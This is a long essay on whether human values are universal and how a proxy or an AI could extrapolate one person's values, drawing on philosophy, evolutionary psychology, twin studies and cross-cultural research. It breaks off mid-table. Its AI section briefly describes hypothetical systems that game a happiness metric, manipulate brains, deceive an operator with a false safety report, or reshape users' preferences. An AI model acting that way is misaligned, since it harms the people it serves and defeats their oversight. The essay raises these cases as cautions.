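# Are human values universal or idiosyncratic, and what follows for extrapolating a person's values on their behalf

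## Values, preferences and deciding for another person

Human values are the things people treat as important in running their lives, such as independence, loyalty, pleasure or security. Psychologists, anthropologists and philosophers disagree about how far people share these values. Some think that people everywhere care about much the same things and differ mainly in their circumstances and beliefs. Others think that even people's most basic values differ. The dispute matters in practice because relatives, doctors, policymakers and now AI systems often have to work out what somebody would want when that person cannot tell them. The more values people share, the more a stranger can infer about one person's values from what other people value.

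Maria, a hypothetical patient, can no longer speak for herself because of an illness, and she left no written instructions. Her doctors can offer a treatment that would prolong her life but leave her dependent on other people. Her proxy must accept or refuse it on her behalf and has three pieces of evidence. Maria once ranked independence first in a questionnaire about what mattered to her. She has repeatedly given up independence for her family, for instance by turning down a job abroad to stay near her parents. And most people like her accept the treatment.

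The questionnaire is a reason to refuse the treatment, and the other patients' choices are a reason to accept it. Maria's own conduct could support either choice. She seems willing to trade independence for her family, which looks like a reason to accept. But she gave up independence to look after them, whereas the treatment would have them looking after her, and a woman who puts her family first might refuse it for that reason.

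### What the proxy is trying to find out

Independence is one of Maria's values because she treats it as important across many situations. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) uses the word similarly, for desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. A preference is narrower because it ranks one option above another in a particular choice, here treatment above no treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, meaning that they belong to someone and always compare one thing with another.

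Values influence preferences but do not determine them. Maria may prefer treatment when she considers her family and prefer refusal when she considers her independence. Philosophers call these partial preferences, and they call her overall verdict her total preference. Her proxy needs to know her total preference, but she may not have one. If Maria never compared the two options, thinking about them might have revealed a ranking she already had, which the proxy could try to discover. But it might instead have led her to either answer, depending on how her thinking went, or to no answer, because she could find no common basis for comparing a dependent life with an earlier death. The encyclopedia entry allows for all of these possibilities, and it quotes Robert Nozick's view that reasons have no weights until a person assigns them in deciding. If Nozick is right about Maria, her proxy is asking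 about a decision that she never made and that nobody else could have made for her.

Maria's questionnaire answer is a stated preference, which is what a person says she wants or values when asked. A revealed preference is one that an observer attributes to her based on what she chooses. In economists' formal version, where *C(B)* is whatever a person chooses from a set of options *B*, *X* is at least as good as *Y* for her if and only if some *B* contains both and *X* is in *C(B)*. By this rule, turning down the job reveals that staying near her parents was at least as good for Maria as going abroad. It reveals nothing about long-term care, because that was not one of the options.

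An observer can also misread a person's preferences because her choices depend on which options are available. The encyclopedia gives the example of a dinner guest who leaves the last apple in the bowl, but would have taken an apple if there had also been an orange. She leaves the last apple to be polite, not because she likes apples any less, but an observer couldn't tell that from her choices alone.

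*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) reports an online experiment in which people wrote prompts for an AI agent that would decide on their behalf and also gave it a record of their past choices. The past choices guided the agent better than the prompts did, largely because people struggled to put their preferences into words, though the advantage varied considerably from person to person. This is only limited support for trusting Maria's conduct over her questionnaire, because the participants were not deciding whether to go on living, and Maria's proxy has no record of her earlier choices about treatment.

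Maria's words and actions might both differ from what she would want if she thought it through. An idealised preference is what a person would want if she were better informed, reasoned more clearly or reflected more. The philosopher Richard Arneson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asks for thorough deliberation with all the pertinent information, in a calm mood and with no errors of reasoning. Suppose Maria put independence first because she pictured dependence as lying ignored on a ward. If life after the treatment would be nothing like that, her idealised preference may be for treatment even though her stated one leaned against it. Extrapolation means working out idealised preferences from evidence about the person as she is. The encyclopedia concedes that there does not seem to be any easy way to do this.

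### Four senses of "universal"

How much the proxy can learn about Maria from the other patients' choices depends on what people have in common. The claim that human values are universal can mean at least four things.

Calling human values universal can mean that all humans have the same psychological mechanisms: they feel pain, grow attached to particular people, and pick up norms from those around them. A proxy relies on these mechanisms even to interpret Maria's conduct, for instance in assuming that giving up the job was a sacrifice for her. But they don't guarantee that people end up valuing the same things. Almost every child can learn a language, but children in Lima and Osaka learn different ones, and a mechanism for picking up local norms could produce results just as varied. Nor can anyone safely infer from a trait found everywhere that a shared mechanism produces it. The Open Encyclopedia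 of Cognitive Science counts music, language, ownership and the use of fire as cultural universals, but cautions that such traits may partly reflect shared environments, or cultures that evolved separately towards the same result.

A stronger claim is that all humans recognise the same set of values, whatever mechanism produces them. The evidence for this is fairly good. Schwartz and Bardi describe ten broad types of value that people recognised in almost all of 63 nations. Independence belongs to the type they call self-direction. Researchers in 18 countries added values they thought the survey had missed, but none expressed a new kind of motivation. Maria's proxy could use the ten types as a checklist of what might be at stake for her.

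People who tick the same word may mean different things by it. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) collected open-ended answers and found conflicting definitions even of truthfulness, a value that seems uncontroversial. Schwartz and Bardi partly answer this worry. They treat 45 single values as having nearly equivalent meanings everywhere, based on analyses of how the values related to one another within each of 47 cultures. But two people can agree that honesty goes with loyalty and has little to do with power, and still disagree about whether a kind lie is dishonest.

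People can also recognise the same values and rank them differently. Maria and her brother may both care about independence and family but rank them in opposite orders. Priorities would be shared if all humans ranked the values in the same order, and the proxy needs something close to this to infer from "most patients accept" that Maria would accept. Schwartz and Bardi found that national samples, on average, ordered the ten types in very similar ways, with benevolence at the top and power at the bottom, while individuals within every society had quite different priorities. These findings are compatible because averages can hide differences between individuals. Suppose that in each of two towns half the people rate independence 7 and loyalty 3, and the other half do the reverse. Both towns average 5 for each value, although nobody in either town gave those ratings.

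The proxy can learn from other patients' values even if those patients don't all agree. If nine in ten patients like Maria value living longer with their families above independence, that is evidence about her. It is weaker evidence than it would be for a patient nobody knew, because Maria's questionnaire is a reason to suspect that she is in the minority.

Finally, the claim may be that there is agreement after reflection, meaning that all humans would reach the same verdicts under ideal reflection. People who rank their values identically today might still disagree after reflecting. Maria and a friend may both put independence first, Maria because she has a mistaken picture of dependence and the friend because she hates being helped. If both had accurate information, only Maria would change her mind. Conversely, people who disagree now only because one of them has the facts wrong could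 come to agree. A proxy needs agreement after reflection to argue that Maria would have come round to what any thoughtful person chooses. Without it, the proxy has to extrapolate from Maria's own starting point and cannot substitute other people's reflections, however careful, for hers. Agreement after reflection is also the hardest of these claims to test, since nobody has ever reflected ideally.

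### Substituted judgment and best interests

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes two standards for a proxy in law and medical ethics. Under substituted judgment, the proxy works out what the patient would have wanted in the circumstances if she had been able to decide. This standard is based on respect for autonomy. The patient was entitled to run her own life, and following her reasoning is the closest anyone can now come to letting her do so. Under best interests, the proxy chooses what would be good for the patient, on grounds of beneficence. In law, this has traditionally meant a generic judgment about what a reasonable person would want, based on goods such as comfort, freedom from pain and the recovery of lost capacities.

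A proxy can apply the generic version of best interests to a stranger because it relies on what is good for people in general. That requires shared values and, where goods conflict, as life and independence do here, something like shared priorities. Substituted judgment requires knowing what Maria cared about, in what order, and preferably why. If everyone in her position ranked the same values in the same order, the two standards would rarely give different answers, and a proxy could skip finding out about her. The more people's priorities differ, the more the proxy's choice of standard matters.

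The orthodox view ranks the standards a proxy should use. The proxy should honour an advance directive (instructions that the patient wrote while competent) if there is one. Otherwise, the proxy should use substituted judgment, drawing on the patient's past decisions and values. Best interests come last, for patients who have never been competent or about whom the proxy knows too little. Maria left no directive, so her proxy starts with substituted judgment. The ranking covers cases where information is missing, but Maria's proxy has plenty. Substituted judgment relies on both past decisions and past values, and the ranking has no rule for when they conflict, as Maria's do.

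Falling back on best interests would not resolve the proxy's difficulty either. The encyclopedia entry argues that on any reasonable theory of well-being, a large part of what is good for a person is attaining what she values, so a proxy who judges Maria's interests carefully has to ask again about her independence and her family. But the standards differ in how much authority they give to the answer. The entry imagines someone who has never been competent and who values something that would be terribly destructive to her other values. Best interests let the proxy protect those other values, whereas substituted judgment aims at the choice the patient herself would have made.

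Substituted judgment has a further problem when a patient's values have changed. The entry describes a woman who once valued independence above all else and firmly opposed prolonging her life if she developed Alzheimer's disease. Now, in its moderate stages, she has lost that commitment but still values her ties to her family. Ronald Dworkin would have the proxy follow her earlier wishes, because he holds that authority belongs to a person who can act on her own convictions, and she is now too confused to do so. Agnieszka Jaworska distinguishes having values from being able to act on them. In her view, the woman still has values, and part of a proxy's role is to help her act on them. Jaworska's position seems stronger when the remaining values are plainly the patient's own. The conflict arises for Maria if she is confused but awake, but not if she is permanently unconscious, because she would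 then have no present values to set against her past ones.

### How the question reached AI

AI researchers met the same problem when they tried to give machines goals and could not write those goals down. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, discusses an earlier proposal to teach a system to recognise happy faces and voices, then have it produce as many as possible. The system would score highest by manufacturing huge numbers of cheap animatronic dolls that set off the recogniser. Forbidding dolls would help little, because the system would turn to the nearest method still allowed, such as manipulating the pleasure centres of people's brains. The alternative, value learning, is to build a system that infers what people value instead of giving it a fixed goal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares worked, presented the paper as the last of six major reports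 on its research agenda (MIRI, *New report*, 2015).

A system that infers what people value has roughly the same kinds of evidence as Maria's proxy. Soares gives a case in which behaviour and apparent satisfaction mislead. An operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, use the resources it saves to improve the operator's life, and falsely report that the friend is safe. If the operator trusts the report, she may well prefer what she sees in the second case, but she would be horrified if she knew what had happened.

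Behaviour is also limited evidence of a person's values, because people care about far more than they ever get to act on (de Font-Reaulx 2025, *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*). A system therefore has to predict the rest. De Font-Reaulx proposes that human values have a rational structure in which some generate others, so a model can infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. If Maria valued independence because she hated being a burden, her proxy can apply that reason to the treatment decision, even though she never made a choice about treatment.

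Soares also considers operators who do not know what they intend. An operator might, for example, tell a system to do what she would want if she had more knowledge and more time to think. This is also extrapolation. Its most ambitious form is coherent extrapolated volition, which would extrapolate the wishes of humanity as a whole. Soares warns that a powerful system searching for arguments to settle the operator's mind could find some that are extremely persuasive but invalid. Asking her which arguments are valid would not be a safe check, because she would already have heard them and might have been persuaded.

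Much of current practice relies on simpler evidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they favour. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects to the assumption that such preferences adequately represent human values. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations, gives a concrete reason to doubt it. People say they want factually correct AI, but when they rate particular answers they reward what feels right given what they already believe, so a system that learns from the ratings also learns their misconceptions. Here the stated preference looks like the better guide, whereas the experiment with written prompts found the opposite. Neither kind of evidence is more reliable in general, so an instruction to do what people "really" want leaves the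 designers to decide which kind to rely on, and when.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that preferences operate at several layers and that it is unclear which layer has authority. It adds a difficulty that Maria's proxy does not face. Maria's preferences will not change while the proxy deliberates, but people form and revise theirs partly through interacting with AI systems, so a system could satisfy its users very well by changing what they want.

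## The evolutionary argument for a shared human nature

When Maria's proxy reads her turning down a job abroad as a sacrifice, the proxy assumes that Maria's mind works much like other people's. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, make an evolutionary argument for that assumption. They argue that people's genetic differences do not give them different kinds of mind, as they might if genes build brains and people differ genetically in thousands of ways. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides helped to found evolutionary psychology, which explains the mind's mechanisms by the problems they solved for human ancestors.

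### Why complex adaptations end up in everyone

An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped its bearers or their relatives to reproduce. Some adaptations, such as the ability to digest milk as an adult, need only one gene. Complex adaptations have many parts that only work together. The female reproductive system includes a uterus, fallopian tubes, hormone receptors in the brain and a system for producing milk, and thousands of genes must act together to build it. Tooby and Cosmides compare such systems to a car engine, which stops if a mechanic significantly alters almost any one part.

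Sexual reproduction tends to break up complex designs that depend on many genes, because each child gets a random half of each parent's genes. Suppose some people had one design for a mental mechanism and others had a rival design, and each design depended on its own set of a hundred genes. Children of parents with different designs would inherit a mix of the two sets, and neither mechanism would work. So a complex design can only last if almost everyone carries the genes for it.

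Tooby and Cosmides conclude that heritable differences between people are mostly differences of degree within a single design. Stomachs vary in size, shape and acidity, but they all have the same basic plan. The same should be true of minds, since there is no reason to suspect that fundamentally different selective forces shaped them. Everyone may have the same mechanism for aggression, for instance, but it may be triggered more easily in some people.

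Tooby and Cosmides think disease explains why people vary genetically as much as they do. Parasites breed much faster than their hosts, so over one person's lifetime a strain can adapt closely to that person's proteins. Sexual reproduction gives each child a combination of proteins that the parasites have not met before. Tooby and Cosmides compare this to three houses with the same floor plan, one of wood, one of brick and one of stone. Termites from the wooden house cannot eat the other two, but the rooms are the same in all three. The argument about scattered genes does not depend on this hypothesis.

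### The six-gene calculation

In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gives a short version of the argument for readers interested in AI. He imagines a complex adaptation that needs six genes, each present in a tenth of the population. If people inherit the genes independently, the chance of having all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The table extends his calculation to other frequencies and to a hundred genes, which is closer to the number Tooby and Cosmides have in mind.

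| Share of people carrying each gene | People with all 6 genes | People with all 100 genes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 1,000,000 | effectively nobody |
| 50% | 1 in 64 | effectively nobody |
| 90% | 53% | 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 94% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 90% |

Natural selection has very little effect on the genes in the top row. Only one in 100,000 carriers of any one of the six genes also has the other five. Even if the complete adaptation gave people 10% more surviving children, each gene would raise its carriers' average by only 0.0001%, and chance would outweigh an advantage that small.

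The exact figure depends on what "10%" means. People inherit two copies of most genes, so if 10% of the copies in the population are the useful version, 19% of people have at least one, and about one person in 21,000 has at least one for all six genes. The adaptation would still be far too rare to evolve. Yudkowsky's example also starts with all six genes together, whereas he thinks adaptations arise one gene at a time: gene A spreads because it is useful alone, then gene B spreads because it improves on A, and so on. The calculation only shows why a finished complex adaptation can't stay at a low frequency.

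A commenter on the post disputed its further claim that A must be nearly universal before there is substantial selection for B. The commenter argued that if 20% of people have A, B still helps one carrier in five. Selection for B is then five times weaker than if everyone had A, but B can spread as long as it does no harm on its own. This is right for two genes, since a 5% advantage shrinks to 1%, which is still enough for B to spread. But if B depends on five partner genes, each at 20%, its advantage shrinks more than 3,000-fold. And if A and B help each other, A's advantage grows as B becomes more common, so both should normally keep spreading until nearly everyone has them. The objection therefore changes the order of events more than the outcome, unless something holds A at 20%.

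### What could keep people different

Frequency-dependent selection could hold it there. Under this kind of selection, a trait is more advantageous the rarer it is. If birds learn to look for the most common colour of moth, and most moths are brown, green moths survive better until they become common and the birds switch. As a result, neither colour takes over. Another commenter suggested that human personalities work like this, with many rare types doing well partly because they are rare.

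Tooby and Cosmides had already considered this possibility, and they accept that a single gene can switch between two complex designs. A gene on the Y chromosome starts male development, but it does not contain the instructions for a male body. Men and women both carry nearly all the genes for both designs, so even this difference rests on genes they share. Personality types could work in the same way, although Tooby and Cosmides expect circumstances to do most of the switching, because a gene fixes a person's strategy at conception, and that strategy may not suit their life. They ask anyone who proposes such types to show that many traits vary together, that the combination makes adaptive sense, and that each type does worse as it becomes more common. In 1990 they knew of no personality traits that had passed all these tests. This is a reason for caution about personality types, but it doesn't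 rule them out as firmly as the scattering of genes rules out rival sets of a hundred genes.

Small genetic changes may also have large effects. Sotala (2010), in *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, makes this case, summarising Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending's book *The 10,000 Year Explosion*. Cochran and Harpending agree that people have probably not had time to evolve new complex adaptations in the past 50,000 years, but argue that minor ones can spread quickly. For example, a Russian scientist bred friendly, domesticated foxes in only forty years. Unlike male wolves, male dogs generally do not put much effort into raising their pups, though dogs separated from wolves only about 15,000 years ago.

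The book also claims that human populations differ psychologically. This is much more contentious, and animals that people bred for temperament are weak evidence for it. Tooby and Cosmides reported that 85% of human genetic variation lies within groups, and took this as evidence against distinct human types. Sotala relays the reply that 70% of the genetic variation in dogs lies within breeds, and that many small differences can add up if they are in the same direction. So the 85% figure does not settle the question, but the reply gives no evidence that human groups differ in what they value. Tooby and Cosmides allow that some traits, such as the typical threshold for anger, might differ a little between populations.

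Differences between individuals matter more for Maria's proxy, and the argument for a common design allows for large ones. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that everyone has the capacity for pity, apart from people in whom the mechanism is broken, but that how much pity people feel varies dramatically. Tooby and Cosmides could accept this, since they expect variation in strength. But a person's priorities depend on strength. Maria and her brother could have the same mechanisms for attachment and for resenting control, differ only in how strongly each one operates, and so rank family and independence in opposite orders. Shared mechanisms therefore give very little support to the claim that people share priorities.

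### From shared machinery to shared values

The evolutionary argument might still support the weaker claim that people recognise the same values. But suppose two identical machines each make as many copies as possible of the first object they are handed. If one is handed a paperclip and the other a pencil, they will have entirely different goals despite sharing the same mechanism. There is also no fact about what such a machine's goal really is until it is handed an object. If people acquire their deepest values in this way, studying the design they share will not reveal what those values are.

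Tooby and Cosmides expect the same design to produce different people. They distinguish innate psychology, which they think everyone shares, from manifest psychology, or how a person thinks and behaves. A child born among the Yanomamö of the Amazon could expect a life of violent conflict, while one born among the !Kung of southern Africa could expect a relatively peaceful life. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that children's minds use early cues, such as how their families treat them, to set how readily they resort to violence. Two adults with different childhoods might therefore disagree about violence even though the same mechanism worked properly in both.

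Ideas can vary even more freely. When a reader asked whether the unity of humankind extended to ideas, Yudkowsky said it did not, because people can make many coordinated changes to an idea or an invention at once. To the extent that someone's values come from a religion or a political movement, the argument about genes hardly applies to them.

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner doubts that genes could specify most values directly. He uses the fear of death as an example. People learn the concept of death, and it probably ends up in different neurons in different brains, so genes could not create the fear by wiring particular neurons in advance. Genes could wire a detector for cute faces, because signals from the eyes arrive at predictable places. Turner infers that genes supply fairly simple machinery, such as basic rewards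 and ways of learning, and that values develop from it. He put the chance that genes have direct access to several of the more interesting mental events at about 3%.

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala defines values as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, a term from reinforcement learning for estimates of how much reward to expect. On this definition, two people with the same reward circuitry could have different values if they had learned to expect reward from different things.

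One critic of Turner's post thought he had overlooked the older parts of the brain. Circuits for fear and aggression evolved before the cortex, where people form most of their concepts, and the cortex learns partly by predicting what those circuits will do. The idea of an armed stranger could become frightening in this way without any gene locating that idea in the brain. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the process works for abstract concepts. If it does, people with quite different experiences could still come to fear and want similar things, because the same older circuits influenced what they learned.

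The disagreement is therefore largely about how much content the shared machinery has. Tooby and Cosmides (2015) reject the view that the mind consists mainly of general-purpose learning mechanisms, which they call the most consequential false assumption of traditional social science. They expect the mind to have many specialised mechanisms, such as one for sexual jealousy that responds to signs of infidelity. The more such mechanisms there are, the more values people should have in common.

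Their 1990 paper also suggests that the more a trait affects reproduction, the more alike selection makes people in it. People therefore differ more over hat colours and beliefs about gods than over wanting to breathe or to avoid pain. Maria's proxy can safely assume that she would want to avoid pain. Selection is much less likely to have made everyone willing to accept the same number of years of dependence on family for an extra year of life.

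*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay from an online AI alignment forum, proposes that AI systems should take "human values" to mean people's evolved preferences about outcomes, as an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition. It acknowledges a similar limit, which is that evolved moral intuitions give only a partial ordering. They clearly oppose killing everyone and favour fairness, but they leave societies free to weigh individual rights against group cohesion in different ways. The essay also acknowledges that many hypotheses in evolutionary psychology are plausible but untested.

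The proposal still requires extrapolation. People evolved to love sugar and fat, which now makes many of them ill, and for such cases the author suggests asking what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. A commenter added that tribalism and the desire to dominate also evolved. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider the implications for AI of arguments that challenge values based on their evolutionary origins. An evolutionary explanation of a value does not by itself give anyone a reason to act on it. Tooby and Cosmides similarly warn that evolutionary function means reproduction, which is a very different standard from happiness or well-being.

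### Twin studies of values

Twin studies give a rough idea of how much people's values differ because of their genes. As Hagenbeek, Hirzinger and colleagues (2023), in *Maximizing the value of twin studies in health and behaviour*, describe the classical design, researchers compare how closely identical twins resemble each other with how closely non-identical twins do. Identical twins have practically the same genes, while non-identical twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home. If *r*ᵢ is the correlation between identical twins and *r*ₙ the correlation between non-identical twins, the simplest version of the model divides the differences between people as follows:

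- genes (heritability): 2(*r*ᵢ − *r*ₙ)
- the environment that twins share: 2*r*ₙ − *r*ᵢ
- everything else: 1 − *r*ᵢ

Suppose identical twins' ratings of independence correlate at 0.45 and non-identical twins' at 0.25. Genetic differences then account for 40% of the variation, the shared home for 5%, and everything else for 55%. That 55% includes experiences that only one twin had and measurement errors, such as a child ticking the wrong box.

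*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values. In most studies, and for most values, identical twins were more alike than non-identical ones, which points to a genetic contribution. Two studies looked for this contribution in children. *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values* (Knafo and Spinath) surveyed 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11, and *Values in Middle Childhood* (Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam) studied 174 pairs of seven-year-olds in Israel. The Israeli study cites the German one as evidence of a genetic contribution before adolescence, the period in which many theories say people form their values.

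Miller (2022), in *The heritability of human values*, describes the heritability of traits related to values as mild to moderate. He also cites two estimates that are not specific to values: an average heritability of 0.49 across 17,804 human traits, from a 2015 analysis, and about 0.40 for the main personality traits.

Kandler and colleagues (2016) asked whether children's values resemble their parents' because of upbringing or shared genes. They used ratings of eight core values from 399 pairs of twins and many of the twins' parents. They concluded that the resemblance was mainly genetic, and that the largest source of differences in people's priorities was environmental influence that family members did not share. Growing up in the same family seemed to do little to make people's priorities alike.

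The genetic part of that conclusion is less secure than it looks. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* explains that parents can pass on culture in a pattern that mimics genetic inheritance. Researchers then cannot separate the two without data on families split up by adoption or fostering. Twin studies also assume that identical twins are not raised more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their values.

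Miller argues that the heritability of values is evidence against the theory that Turner and his colleague Quintin Pope built on Turner's argument, because he thinks the theory gives genes too small a role. Turner and Pope replied that the theory predicts no particular level of heritability, and that a rough guess for values would be about half. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, explained how learned values could be heritable. If people are born with slightly different reward systems, they will tend to learn different things from similar experiences. He imagines a girl whose reward system predisposes her towards authoritarian ideas. She does not hold them during her sheltered childhood because she has not encountered them, but they appeal to her when she does. This would also explain why the heritability of many traits rises with age, which Miller had counted against the theory.

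We can't use heritability to settle whether people have a common core of values either, because it only describes the sources of the differences between them. Tooby and Cosmides point out that having two legs has a heritability of zero, since practically everyone is born with two, although genes specify the number. Likewise, a value that everyone held equally strongly would have zero heritability, even if it had a genetic basis. A common core is also compatible with high heritability. Suppose everyone has the same mechanism for using aggression when it is likely to work. Strong people will use it more often, and because strength is heritable, aggressiveness will be too. A heritability of 0.4 also doesn't show how far apart people are, since it could occur in a population where everyone rates honesty 6 or 7 out of 7, or in one where the ratings run from 1 to 7.

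For Maria's proxy, it is more useful to know how much people's values still vary after accounting for genes and family upbringing. If Maria had an identical twin who grew up in the same house, the twin would probably be a better guide to her priorities than a stranger. But the twin might never have had to choose between a job abroad and her parents, and might rank independence and family in the opposite order from Maria.

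## Ethnographic records and experiments across societies

Evolutionary theory gives reasons to expect people to share psychological mechanisms, but it doesn't settle how similar their values end up being. To find out, anthropologists have studied written descriptions of hundreds of societies, while economists and psychologists have asked people in many countries to make the same decision. Maria's proxy would learn most from a finding that people everywhere rank independence and family the same way. The studies mostly support the weaker conclusion that people in very different societies approve of many of the same things but make different choices when those things conflict.

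### Traits that every known people has

The anthropologist Donald Brown compiled the best-known list of human universals in 1989 from traits that ethnographers had noted. *Human Universals* (Brown, 1991) presents them as an ethnography of "The Universal People". *Human universals, human nature & human culture* (Brown, 2004) defines a universal as a feature that all peoples known to ethnography and history have, as far as anyone has examined the record.

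*Donald E. Brown's List of Human Universals* includes antonyms, baby talk, cooking, envy, etiquette and beliefs about death. An introductory note describes most of the entries as "surface" traits of behaviour and language. The list leaves out traits that most but not all cultures have, as well as mental structures that only experiments reveal.

Few entries on Brown's list are values. Every people has beliefs about death, but Maria's proxy cannot learn from this whether people would accept dependence to postpone it. Two societies can both have etiquette yet disagree about every rule. The evidence for the list is also hard to check. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) object that Brown's book provides no data and treat its claims as hypotheses.

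### Seven kinds of cooperation in 60 societies

Curry and colleagues gathered data on one group of values to test the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, meaning situations in which everyone can gain. Using game theory, they identified seven kinds of behaviour that solve such problems: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's property. Bravery and deference help because rivals who display their strength, and let the weaker one back down, avoid the harm of a fight. The theory predicts that no society will consider any of the seven bad.

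The researchers studied a sample of 60 societies from six regions of the world, using a large archive of ethnographies called the Human Relations Area Files. The archive had at least 1,200 pages on each society, and a trained ethnographer had lived in each one for more than a year. The researchers extracted 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Two researchers read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then read the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant.

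The coders' initial agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.58 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For dividing disputed resources it was only 0.14, because the third coder had counted every kind of sharing. The three then discussed their differences until they agreed, which left 962 observations, 961 of them positive. The exception came from the Chuuk, a Pacific island people, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of others. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk described respect for property as good.

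This near-unanimity covers only cases where an ethnographer had written something relevant. Sixty societies and seven behaviours make 420 combinations, and the researchers found evidence for 264 of them, leaving 37% with no data. They found approval of respecting property in 54 societies, but of dividing disputed resources in only nine. Some gaps probably reflect thin records, since the researchers found more of the seven values in societies with more ethnographic paragraphs, but nine societies are still weak support for calling a value universal.

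The coding rules also counted a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as a positive judgment, although an ethnographer might use those words when nobody in the society had praised either. I doubt this accounts for all 961 observations, but it makes the total less impressive.

The theory is hard to refute with examples because it allows people to condemn a cooperative act, such as bank robbers' loyalty to each other, when it gets in the way of some larger form of cooperation. The psychologist Paul Bloom, commenting on the study, asked what would count against the theory. He mentioned utilitarian friends who give family ties no special moral weight, and anarchists who reject deference. Curry and colleagues replied that they had looked for societies with such views and found none, so these people were probably outliers. This is a fair defence of a claim about societies, but it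 does not help a proxy, because Maria may be an outlier too.

The seven behaviours do not include independence, and the philosopher David Wong asked in another commentary whether the scheme had room for autonomy. The coders' instructions do include "caring for a frail relative" as an example of helping family. So the study is some evidence that Maria's relatives would think it right to look after her, but it is not evidence of whether she would want them to.

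The researchers also could not measure how societies rank the seven values, but they had the impression that the rankings differed. Some societies seemed to put family before the wider group, while others did the reverse. Societies also seemed to differ on whether the duty to take revenge outweighed group harmony. Wong gives an example from within Confucianism. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, whereas the later Confucian Xunzi told sons to follow righteousness over their fathers.

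Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, two other commentators, describe an experiment in which people disagreed about what fairness requires. One player did three times as much work as another to earn a shared sum. The player who had worked more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the other preferred an equal split as fairer.

### A machine reading of 256 societies

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the research to 256 societies by counting words instead of having people judge each paragraph. They listed words and phrases for each value, such as "alliance" for group loyalty and "equal share" for fairness. Software calculated the proportion of each paragraph that came from each list, for 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. To check the method, they used the word counts to predict the earlier hand coding. The table shows the percentage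 of societies in which each method found each value.

| Value | 60 societies, coded by hand | Same 60, from word counts | Other 196, from word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Group loyalty | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Bravery | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

The word counts were too high for most values. Part of the excess for bravery arises because the new list also covered generosity. But of the 579 paragraphs in the original sample that the software flagged for family values, the hand coders had found those values in only 110. The family list includes "clan", "nanna" and "paternoster", so a paragraph could be flagged for mentioning a grandmother or a prayer. Alfano and colleagues argue that the software probably made similar errors in both groups of societies,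 and that the values are therefore about as common in the other 196 as in the original 60.

Even if that is right, the software could not distinguish praise from blame, so it would score a sentence condemning people who help their families the same as one praising them. The larger study therefore makes it more likely that people everywhere have moral views about family, property and the other topics, but the evidence that they approve of behavior such as helping family still comes mainly from the 60 societies.

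When the researchers read some of the paragraphs themselves, they found apparent counter-examples. One ethnographer reported that the !Kung do not value fighting and that their heroes are healers. Another wrote that Pashtun adults encourage children to steal and treat a successful theft as a sign of self-reliance. The researchers interpret such cases as conflicts between values, in which courage or resourcefulness outweighs respect for property. This interpretation fits the Pashtun case better than the !Kung one, although people who reject fighting may still admire other kinds of courage. Whether or not it is right, children in different societies would get different advice about robbing a neighbour.

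### The ultimatum game

Ethnographies are better at recording what people approve of than what they will give up for it. Economists use the ultimatum game to study what people will give up. One player, the proposer, receives a sum, say 100 coins, and offers some of it to another player, the responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept a single coin, and a proposer who cared only about money and expected this would offer only one.

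University students instead offer 40% to 45% of the money on average, and they reject offers of 20% about half the time. In 1996, researchers found that the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon, offered much less. *In Search of Homo Economicus*, by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, reported the results when a team of field researchers took the game to 15 small-scale societies, usually with at least a day's wages at stake. The offers and rejections below come from a fuller account, *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005).

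| Society | Average offer | Offers rejected | Relevant custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | Little sharing outside the family |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 | Many hunters share meat only for fear of gossip and ostracism |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 | Accepting a gift creates a debt |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | Accepting a gift creates a debt |
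| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 | Hunters leave their catch for the camp to share |

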